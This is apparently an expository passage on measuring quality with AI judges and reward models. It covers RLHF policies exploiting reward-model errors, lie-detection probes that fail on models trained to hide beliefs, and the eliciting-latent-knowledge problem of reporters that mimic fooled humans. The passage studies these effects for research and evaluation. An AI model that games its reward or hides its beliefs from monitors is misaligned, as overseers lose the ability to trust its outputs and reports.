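Developers use reward models in two main ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the chatbot generates $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a program adjusts the chatbot, which researchers call the *policy*, so that it generates high-scoring answers more often. A penalty usually limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Both methods favour good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates.

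Suppose the quality of a chatbot's answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the best-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 above the average. By the shrinkage formula, half of that is quality. A second reward model that is just as accurate but makes independent errors will score the same answer about 1.25 above the average. With only two answers, the two scores would be about 0.80 and 0.40. Adding candidates therefore widens the gap between the two models' scores without any change in either model.

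Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy often disagreed about which answer was best. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each task. On held-out choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed scored each other's top choices higher than other models did, which suggests that they also shared errors.

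RLHF can change a policy's answers more than best-of-n can, because it can make the policy generate answers that it almost never gave before. In the data on helpful dialogue, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the labels contained little evidence that people like lists. For three of the five reward models in one group, about half of the policy's answers after RLHF were lists. Low test error on the labelled answers does not limit how much reward models can disagree about these new ones.

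Averaging the scores of several reward models helped somewhat. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit summaries, the selected summaries beat the original policy's in 85.3% of comparisons with a single reward model, 87.3% with an average of five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with an average of five with different pretraining seeds. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same human choices, so shared errors may have inflated all three figures. In RLHF, averaging did not remove the habits that all the averaged models rewarded. Half of the answers were still lists, and the summaries roughly doubled in length.

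### Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still be a poor guide for RLHF. Accuracy measures only whether the better answer in a pair has the higher score. RLHF also depends on the size of the difference, because it raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average. If a policy's typical answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order, the scores provide very little signal for training.

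Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the missing property *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the answers a policy generates. They prove a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average quality by a fixed amount. This limit scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises the limit tenfold.

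To test this, they trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters separately with each of six reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. Five were trained in the ordinary way on different mixtures of answers. For the sixth, they compressed the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100%. Quality rose significantly more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

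We cannot infer the usual correlation from six models, one of which was built to make the point, and Razin and colleagues say that the correlation with accuracy is not always negative. Accuracy also mattered more when training continued, because gains from an inaccurate model levelled off sooner and could reverse. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, since only the order of the scores matters.

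The results in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, fit this difference between training policies and best-of-n selection. Nine strong reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. In best-of-n selection, however, the reward model with the lowest benchmark score gave the worst result.

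Larger comparisons also found only a weak relation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in quality from training with it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports training four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The correlation was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. One reason is that some errors do little harm, such as a wrong score for an answer the language model almost never generates. Scoring a common but mediocre answer too low can even help, because it keeps the model from settling on that answer before it finds a better one. A version of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors usually predicted the gains better, though its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

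Some newer reward models write a rationale before they choose between answers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of these models on three benchmarks and then used each to train the same policy. They also had Gemini 3 Pro compare the model's rationale for each correct choice with a reference rationale. A choice counted as unsound if, for example, the model preferred a comforting answer because it had bullet points.

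| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound share of correct choices, Qwen3-14B | Unsound share of correct choices, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| *RewardBench 2* | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model kept improving on tests of science, coding and other skills, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The two reward models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that the rationales caused the different outcomes. Lai and colleagues then provided better evidence by training reward models to match the reference rationales as well as the choices, which produced better policies.

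In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that in creative writing, judges that reasoned before choosing between two stories were more accurate at every size than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached the higher peak rating. The ratings came from a larger model that had been trained on Reddit votes and also answered directly, so it may have shared the direct judges' errors. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the direct judges' policies won 42, or about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's policy at its peak rating began with the same line.

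Those ratings also come from a learned model, and the new stories are unlike the ones it was trained on. Most of the studies above likewise treat a learned model's output as the ground truth. This matters a lot for a claim that readers would prefer one set of stories. It matters less for Razin and colleagues, because they wanted to know how one score changes when a policy is trained on another, and ArmoRM's score is exact for that purpose.

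### Where accuracy carried over

Questions with an answer key avoid that difficulty. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and compared it with the key for all 25,600 answers that the policy generated in a training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers for all 100 training steps. The judge's calibration therefore carried over to answers it had not seen during calibration, even as the policy changed. The policy had only 1.7 billion parameters and the training was short, so harder optimisation might still have produced answers that the judge overrated.

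Even there, accurate scores did not fully translate into better answers. The policy learned from groups of eight answers to the same question, and in 57% of the groups the answers were all right or all wrong. An accurate judge gives every answer in such a group nearly the same score.

Large differences in accuracy also seem to matter more than small ones. Raychev and colleagues found that training a direct judge on labelled stories substantially raised its accuracy, and the policy trained with it reached a peak rating of 961 instead of 476. These ratings have the same weakness as their others, but the difference is much bigger.

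Developers can look for some problems before they train a policy. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends sampling about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and scoring them with both the old and the new reward model. For any behaviour $f$, such as using a list, the developer then calculates

$$\operatorname{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

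among the answers to each prompt and averages the result over prompts. A positive value forecasts more lists. Because each covariance compares answers to a single prompt, the arbitrary $C(x)$ drops out. The forecast describes the policy that generated the answers, so the developer has to repeat the calculation as training changes it.

### Judges that agree with people

Developers usually validate a judge model by how often its verdicts match human ones, which can hide a systematic bias. For example, two judges might both recognize the better answer in three quarters of pairs, while in the rest one picks at random and the other always picks the answer listed first. If the better answer is equally likely to be listed first or second, both judges agree with a perfect human rater on 87.5% of pairs. But the second judge picks the first answer in 62.5% of pairs, so a company that always lists its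 own chatbot first would appear to beat an equally good rival.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges, including two that agreed with people about equally often but differed in how much the order of the answers biased them. On MT-Bench, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 82.9% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 82.5%. When the judges saw every pair in both orders, the share of wins for one position differed from one half by 0.002 for Pro and 0.125 for Flash. Repeating the test would not have revealed the bias, because Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time.

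They also warn that raw agreement includes agreement by chance. Cohen's $\kappa$ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The judge with the highest $\kappa$ on MT-Bench agreed with people on 84.9% of pairs, but its $\kappa$ was only 0.51. Chance cannot account for the whole difference. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement gives a $\kappa$ of 0.70. The rest probably arises because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

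A judge with no position bias can still respond too little to what it is meant to grade. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers compared harmless edits, which changed only a sentence's style or format, with meaningful edits, which made the claim stronger or broader. Three people independently confirmed which edits were which. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict in 21% of cases. Most of the seven judges were small, cheap models, and the best judge changed its verdict after 56% of meaningful edits, so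 stronger judges might do better.

A program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. People may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, but a judge model could match these votes well above chance without assessing what the answers say.

In other cases the problem starts with the question raters had to answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of whether online comments are toxic. Raters had to choose one option even if they thought both "toxic" and "not toxic" were reasonable, and the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody had recorded how many raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried different values for that number.

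If the share was 20% or less, the judge that agreed most often with the majority of raters, Claude Sonnet 3.5, was also the best of the five at deciding which comments to suppress. If the share was 30%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 still agreed most often with the majority, but it made the right decision for 55% of comments, while Mistral Small did so for 84%. The widely quoted loss of 34% is the relative difference between the two figures. It depends on the assumed 30%, but a developer who has only the forced choices cannot rule that value out.

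A more capable judge does not correct a badly chosen question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment meant to count false claims by teams of AI agents. The judge instead marked any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when scored in the same way. The number of such reports differed between experimental conditions, so the error biased the comparison, just as errors related to roads bias an estimate of the roads' effect on forests.

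### What a truth probe detects

A simple probe multiplies a list of activations $h$ by fitted weights and converts the result to a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}h+b).$$

To train it, researchers run a language model on statements that they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and fit $w$ and $b$ to the labels. The activations may differ between true and false statements for many reasons. True statements are more likely to resemble sentences in the model's training data, for example, and more people believe them.

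Suppose a researcher has 1,000 test statements, and common belief is right about 980 of them and wrong about the other 20, such as "Bats are blind." A probe that perfectly detects what most people believe is 98% accurate. A probe that detects truth but makes random mistakes in 5% of cases is 95% accurate. A researcher who selects by accuracy will therefore choose the belief probe, even though it gets all 20 misconceptions wrong and the truth probe gets about 19 of them right.

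In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two published kinds of probe and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. One kind learned from labelled statements and did badly on similar statements with "not" added. The other kind needed no labels and relied on the condition that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. A probe that tracks common belief can also meet this condition, so it does not single out truth.

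Later work has tested probes on lies, meaning outputs that differ from what the model would otherwise give as the correct answer. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two of the detectors were probes, one used the model's output probabilities, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. This is some evidence that their accuracy carries over from one model size to another.

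Cooney also trained 13 models to hide a belief that showed up in their written reasoning. Both probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. The judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. It did well partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

The way lies are labelled may explain why probes trained on prompted lies do not transfer. In one dataset, Liars' Bench, a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. If few of the honest replies followed such an instruction, a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) therefore proposes training each probe on one kind of lie and testing it on three others. Success would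 rule out reliance on cues found only in the first kind, but not on a cue shared by all four.

### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) states the general problem. Suppose a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so the picture looks fine whatever has happened. The model's internal state may contain information about the tampering. The task is to train a *reporter* that uses that internal state to answer questions, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

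People write the training answers for situations they can understand. Let $D(s)$ be the true answer in situation $s$, and $H(s)$ the answer that a person would give after watching the video. A reporter that computes $D$ is called a *direct translator*, and one that computes $H$ is called a *human simulator*. Wherever the people who write the answers are right,

$$D(s)=H(s)=\text{label},$$

so both reporters have zero loss. When a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, $D$ is "no" and $H$ is "yes".

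More labels of the same kind cannot separate the two, because they add only cases where $D$ and $H$ are equal. If a thief fools the people labeling some of the training cases, the human simulator matches their wrong answers and gets a lower loss than the direct translator, much as copying the station thermometer's error lowers the roof box's test error.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to favour the direct translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores whatever a person could not see. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers for picking a situation that fits the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary a great deal, but they are still guesses from what a person would see. If simulating a person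 is much simpler than translating the internal state, this reporter is also simpler than the direct translator, so a preference for simple models would not exclude it.

A developer could also install a second, hidden camera and train on cases where only that camera shows the theft. This would eliminate a reporter that simulates someone watching the first camera, but not one that simulates someone watching both, which would still fail when a thief fooled both cameras.

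## What agreement between models and a reference sample can show

A researcher may run several models on the same cases and trust the readings on which the models agree. This agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the models make their mistakes independently. A second model adds little if it usually makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If both are wrong on a share $c$ of the questions, both are right on a share $0.6+c$, and they agree on a share $0.6+2c$.

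| Both models wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent mistakes) | 68% | 94% |
| 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 20% (identical mistakes) | 100% | 80% |

When accuracy is fixed, a pair can agree more only by sharing more mistakes, so the pair that agrees most provides the least confirmation. A researcher without an answer key can see only the middle column.

### Three models and no answer key

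Agreement between models can show how accurate they are if their mistakes are independent. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, describes a classical result from Kruskal (1977) and Dawid and Skene (1979). Suppose at least three models measure the same yes-or-no quantity, such as whether an online comment is toxic. If each model flags toxic comments more often than other comments, and the models err independently within each of the two groups, then the pattern of their answers determines both the share of toxic comments (the *prevalence*) and every model's error rates, without any labels.

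Three models that each give a yes-or-no answer can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so the researcher observes seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the prevalence and each model's two error rates, so it is plausible that the researcher can estimate them all.

To find the prevalence $\theta$, let $M_j$ be 1 if model $j$ flags a comment and 0 if it doesn't, and let $d_j$ be its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Two models' flags vary together only because both respond to toxicity:

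$$C_{ij} = \operatorname{Cov}(M_i,M_j) = \theta(1-\theta)\,d_i d_j.$$

Let $T$ be the average product of all three models' deviations from their own averages. It equals $\theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)\,d_1d_2d_3$, and therefore

$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

The researcher can calculate the left side from the flags, and the right side contains only $\theta$. Two values of $\theta$ fit, one above a half and one below, and the sign of $T$ determines which is correct.

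For example, suppose 30% of comments are toxic, and each model flags 60% of the toxic comments and 5% of the others. Each model then flags 21.5% of all comments, any two both flag 11.0%, and all three flag 6.5%. The left side of the equation is 0.76, which gives a prevalence of 30%. But if the researcher unknowingly uses three copies of one model, the same formulas give a prevalence of 21.5% and an error rate of zero, because the copies never disagree.

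### Language models err on the same items

Different language models share designs, training texts and sometimes each other's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

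Pairs of models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, as did pairs with the same architecture or similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because models that give the same correct answer are all marked wrong when the key is wrong. But the researchers also rated job applicants by hand, compared 20 models' ratings with their own, and again found highly correlated errors.

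Shared mistakes distort any score based on agreement. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Majority voting also works less well when models make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on about 95% of yes-or-no questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 15 models to a vote on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option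 87% of the time on average.

### When independence fails

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) provides data for checking the three-model method against known answers. Experts had classified 1,000 texts, 65% of them as toxic. Three older language models labelled the same texts. GPT-4 flagged 79.5% of the toxic texts, GPT-4 Turbo 66.2% and Claude-2 34.5%.

If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed 4.5% of the toxic texts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. In fact, all three missed 14.2% and wrongly flagged 4.3%. Applying the formulas above to the published frequencies of the eight patterns gives a prevalence of about 51%, which is 14 points too low, and implies that GPT-4 caught about 97% of the toxic texts. A researcher without the experts' labels would have seen nothing odd, since every estimated rate is between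 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues then consider models whose errors can depend on each other in any way. In that case, the models' answers alone give no information about prevalence. Any pattern of answers could come from models that respond to something unrelated to toxicity, so the toxic share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming that toxic texts get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because both could still get equally many. A method that always reports an interval and guarantees 95% coverage under every form of dependence must, in some cases, report the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

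To narrow the range, the researcher needs outside evidence of accuracy. Suppose a model flags a share $w$ of texts, and earlier tests show that it catches at least a share $a$ of toxic texts and clears at least a share $b$ of harmless ones. The caught toxic texts alone make up at least $a\theta$ of all texts, so $w \ge a\theta$. Applying the same reasoning to the cleared texts gives a lower limit:

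$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}.$$

GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts, and its accuracy figures were 0.795 and 0.871. The prevalence must then be between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widens the range to 46.8% to 74.4%. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, with their own accuracy figures, did not narrow the first range.

Calculating these limits still requires someone to label texts and measure a model's accuracy. The limits are narrower if the researcher records which model gave each answer. Chen and colleagues got a wide range, from 34.8% to 73.1%, when they used only the number of flags per text, because that count treats a flag from Claude-2 the same as one from GPT-4.

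### Different models, different conclusions

Social scientists use language models to label large collections of text, and they often choose among several models and prompts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters. They replicated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, each with several prompts, produced 13 million labels. The researchers used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, and repeated each test with human labels.

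Labels from GPT-4o, the best model, showed a statistically significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Weighting the two kinds of case equally gives an error rate of 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models. High accuracy on single texts did not prevent these errors. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

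A researcher could usually get a desired result by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still true for about 70% of those hypotheses.

These error rates count any mismatch with the test on human labels, which has sampling error of its own. A result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as a mistake, and a second team of human coders would also have produced some of these mismatches. But errors remained common even for results far from the threshold. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

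One response is to define the concept as the output of a specific model and prompt, which is operationalism again. Dell and Rambachan accept that this definition is consistent but object that two economists who measured policy uncertainty with different models or prompts would be studying different things. Each time a new model came out, researchers would also have to decide whether to redo every earlier finding.

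### Correcting an average with a reference sample

Researchers who want to measure policy uncertainty itself can write down rules for what counts and have trained people apply them to cases drawn at random from the population under study. Cases drawn this way and measured by the trusted procedure form a *reference sample*. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 newspaper articles discuss economic policy uncertainty. A language model gives each article a reading $m$ of 1 or 0, and the readings average 0.30. The researcher gives 200 randomly chosen articles labels $y$ by hand and finds that the model missed 16 relevant articles and wrongly flagged 6 others. The labels therefore average 10/200, or 0.05, higher than the readings for the same articles.

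Over all 10,000 articles, the average label equals the average reading plus the average difference between label and reading. The researcher knows the average reading exactly and can estimate the average difference from the random sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{sample}} (y_j-m_j) = 0.30+0.05 = 0.35.$$

Statistical agencies have long corrected cheap census data this way, using small, careful surveys. In machine learning, the method became known as *prediction-powered inference* after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

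The formula requires no assumption about how the model works or which cues it uses. If the model gets worse, the average reading moves away from the truth, but the expected correction changes by the same amount in the other direction, so only the margin of error changes.

| Readings | Average reading | Expected correction | Expected result | 95% margin with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.35 | ±0.096 |
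| Always 0 | 0 | +0.35 | 0.35 | ±0.066 |
| The model above | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.35 | ±0.045 |
| A better model (4 missed, 2 wrongly flagged) | 0.34 | +0.01 | 0.35 | ±0.024 |

Using readings that are always 0 is the same as using the 200 labels alone. The coin flips are worse than that, because they add noise. To prevent this, the researcher can multiply every reading in both terms by a suitable weight, which would be close to zero for coin flips. With the best weight, and a correlation of $\rho$ between readings and labels, the $n$ labels and $N$ readings are as informative as

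$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nN}{n+(N-n)(1-\rho^2)}$$

labels without a model. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.57, so the 200 labelled articles are worth about 450. Dell and Rambachan conclude that a few hundred good labels are often enough for a yes-or-no quantity if the model is reasonably accurate.

The researcher must choose the model and prompt without using these 200 labels. Someone who tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the smallest errors on the sample will underestimate its errors on the other articles.

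The sample must also represent every kind of article. To find rare cases, researchers often label only articles that contain certain keywords, but then they learn nothing about the model's errors on the rest. They can instead label a larger share of the articles with keywords, then weight each group's average error by the group's share of all articles. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 articles contain a keyword, and the researcher labels 100 of these and 100 of the others. If the average errors are 0.23 and 0.03, the correction is $0.1\times0.23+0.9\times0.03$, or 0.05. The unweighted average of the 200 errors would be 0.13.

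The method also works for regression estimates. Sanford and colleagues test for errors related to roads, and the coefficient from that test can also be used as a correction. Subtracting it from the estimated effect of roads removes the bias on average, though the result carries the uncertainty in both numbers.

In tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections of this kind greatly reduced false positives, and one brought the rate to about the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But they also missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels did. Much of this gap arises because the corrections account for errors in the model labels, while the uncorrected analysis treats thousands of faulty labels as if they were exact. Using 1,000 human labels alone did better on average than any method that combined them with model labels.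 This is surprising because, in theory, adding properly weighted model labels should not reduce precision in large samples, so the result may depend on the particular corrections and sample sizes.

### Single readings and faulty references

Correcting the average does not correct individual readings. The researcher knows that the model missed about 8% of the articles and wrongly flagged about 3%, but can't tell which ones outside the 200. Adding 0.05 to each reading would change every 0 to 0.05 and every 1 to 1.05, which are wrong values for any article.

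The same limit applies to groups. If the roof box reads 2 degrees too high on summer days and 2 degrees too low on winter days, its average error over the year may be zero. A reference sample spread over the year would correctly show that the yearly average needs no correction, but January's average would still be 2 degrees too low. To correct it, the engineer needs enough reference readings from January.

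The result is also correct only relative to the reference procedure. If the badly ventilated station thermometer reads 0.3 degrees too high on average, the corrected average will be too high by the same amount.

Producing good labels therefore takes separate work. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) describes a project that measured how often teachers ask "authentic" questions, meaning those whose answers the teacher does not presuppose. Its 74-page coding manual includes instructions for ambiguous cases such as "What else?". Agreement between coders shows that they understand the manual in the same way, but they could still share a mistake, as models can.

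### Labels from another place

Researchers often cannot collect a reference sample where they need one. For example, they use satellite images to study remote or war-torn regions because surveyors cannot easily go there. They may have labels from another region, but to use them they have to assume that some property of the model's errors is the same in both regions.

Suppose a model detects whether farmers have burned a field. In the labelled region, half of the fields were burned, and the model flags 90% of the burned fields and 10% of the others. In a new region without labels, it flags 26% of fields.

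One possible assumption is stable response, which here means that burned and unburned fields produce flags at the same rates in both regions. The flags in the new region then satisfy

$$0.26 = 0.9\,\theta+0.1\,(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{0.26-0.1}{0.9-0.1} = 0.20.$$

The alternative is a *stable relation from reading to quantity*, under which a flagged field is as likely to have been burned in the new region as in the old one. In the labelled region, 90% of flagged fields and 10% of unflagged fields were burned. Applying these shares to the new region gives

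$$\theta = 0.26\times0.9+0.74\times0.1 = 0.308.$$

The same labels and readings give estimates of 20% and about 31%. If the model flags burned and unburned fields at the same rates in both regions, only 69% of flagged fields in the new region were burned, because fires are rarer there and false alarms make up more of the flags. The second calculation assumes that 90% of flagged fields were burned, as in the labelled region, which pulls the estimate towards that region's 50%, much as shrinkage does.

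Each calculation is right for a different kind of new region. Suppose someone forms a new region by selecting fields from the labelled one. If they select by whether the fields were burned, and take 20% burned and 80% unburned, the model will flag 26% and the first calculation will be exact. The second will be exact if they select by the model's flags instead, and take 26% flagged and 74% unflagged.

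Dell and Rambachan consider stable response plausible when the quantity physically produces the signal, as when a fire produces smoke. A new satellite sensor, a different image resolution or an updated model could violate it. They consider the other assumption, "outcome stability", plausible when developers built the reading to forecast the outcome, as with a poverty score from phone records. Anything that changes how common poverty is among people with the same score would violate it. This assumption is hard to meet in a new country, and the phone models that failed to transfer between countries did not meet it.

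When the quantity is rare, the estimate is also more sensitive to errors in the assumption of stable response. If the false alarm rate in the new region is 15% instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 20% to about 15%. The readings can sometimes disprove the assumption. For example, if the model flagged only 5% of the new fields, the formula would give a negative prevalence, which is impossible. A reading of 26% gives a possible prevalence, so it can't disprove the assumption.

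A researcher who wants to assume less can use the limits from Chen and colleagues. If the model detects at least 90% of burned fields in the new region and correctly labels at least 90% of the others as unburned, the prevalence is between 18% and 29%. These assumptions exclude the second estimate, which implies that the model detects only 76% of burned fields.

A few labels from the new region would distinguish between the two assumptions. Of 100 randomly chosen flagged fields, about 69 would be burned under stable response and about 90 under the alternative. Dell and Rambachan point out that existing benchmarks are less helpful because they record how much accuracy falls in a new region, and accuracy can fall under either assumption. A researcher who can get labels for a random sample of all the new fields needs neither assumption and can correct the average directly.

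### Testing the concept itself

Even if coders label a reference sample perfectly, the rules they follow may not capture the concept. To measure uncertainty about economic policy, one economist might count articles that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty, another might ask a language model whether each article conveys that uncertainty, and a third might include only federal policy. Language models can draft many more definitions, and each may give different yearly values.

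Dell and Rambachan choose among them by returning to Cronbach and Meehl's network of expected relations. *Convergent* tests check that a measure correlates with things it should be related to, while *discriminant* tests check that it does not simply reproduce something else. For example, a measure of trust should not turn out to measure income.

The two kinds of test can favour different measures. Suppose a researcher has two sets of rules, A and B, that use the text of a country's newspapers to score how much its people trust strangers. In this invented example, trust measured by a survey has a correlation of 0.60 with national income.

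| | Correlation with surveyed trust | Correlation with income | Correlation with surveyed trust, holding income constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

B does better on the convergent test, but its correlation with surveyed trust is only slightly above $0.70\times0.60$, or 0.42, which is what a score related to trust only through income would have. A correlates less strongly with the survey but contains more information about trust beyond what income provides.

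Shared errors can make these tests misleading. If one language model scores both trust and optimism from the same articles, and gives well-written articles higher scores on both, the two scores will correlate even if trust and optimism do not. Li and Ni measured this effect for two scores of how difficult an image is for a network. The scores' errors had a correlation of 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run, so Li and Ni calculated the correlation between scores from different runs. A researcher studying trust could likewise compare the model's trust scores with a survey or with behaviour, such as how often people return lost wallets.

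Dell and Rambachan compare this process to the limits on prevalence, because each expected relation excludes some candidate measures but usually leaves several. When a test fails, either the measure or the expected relation may be wrong. If a measure of trust does not predict lending between neighbours, for example, trust may matter less for lending than economists thought. More labels made with the same rules would not show which is wrong. An experiment that changed trust but not income would be better evidence, as adding fatty acids to skimmed milk was for the infrared formulas, but researchers can seldom change how much a country's people trust each other.
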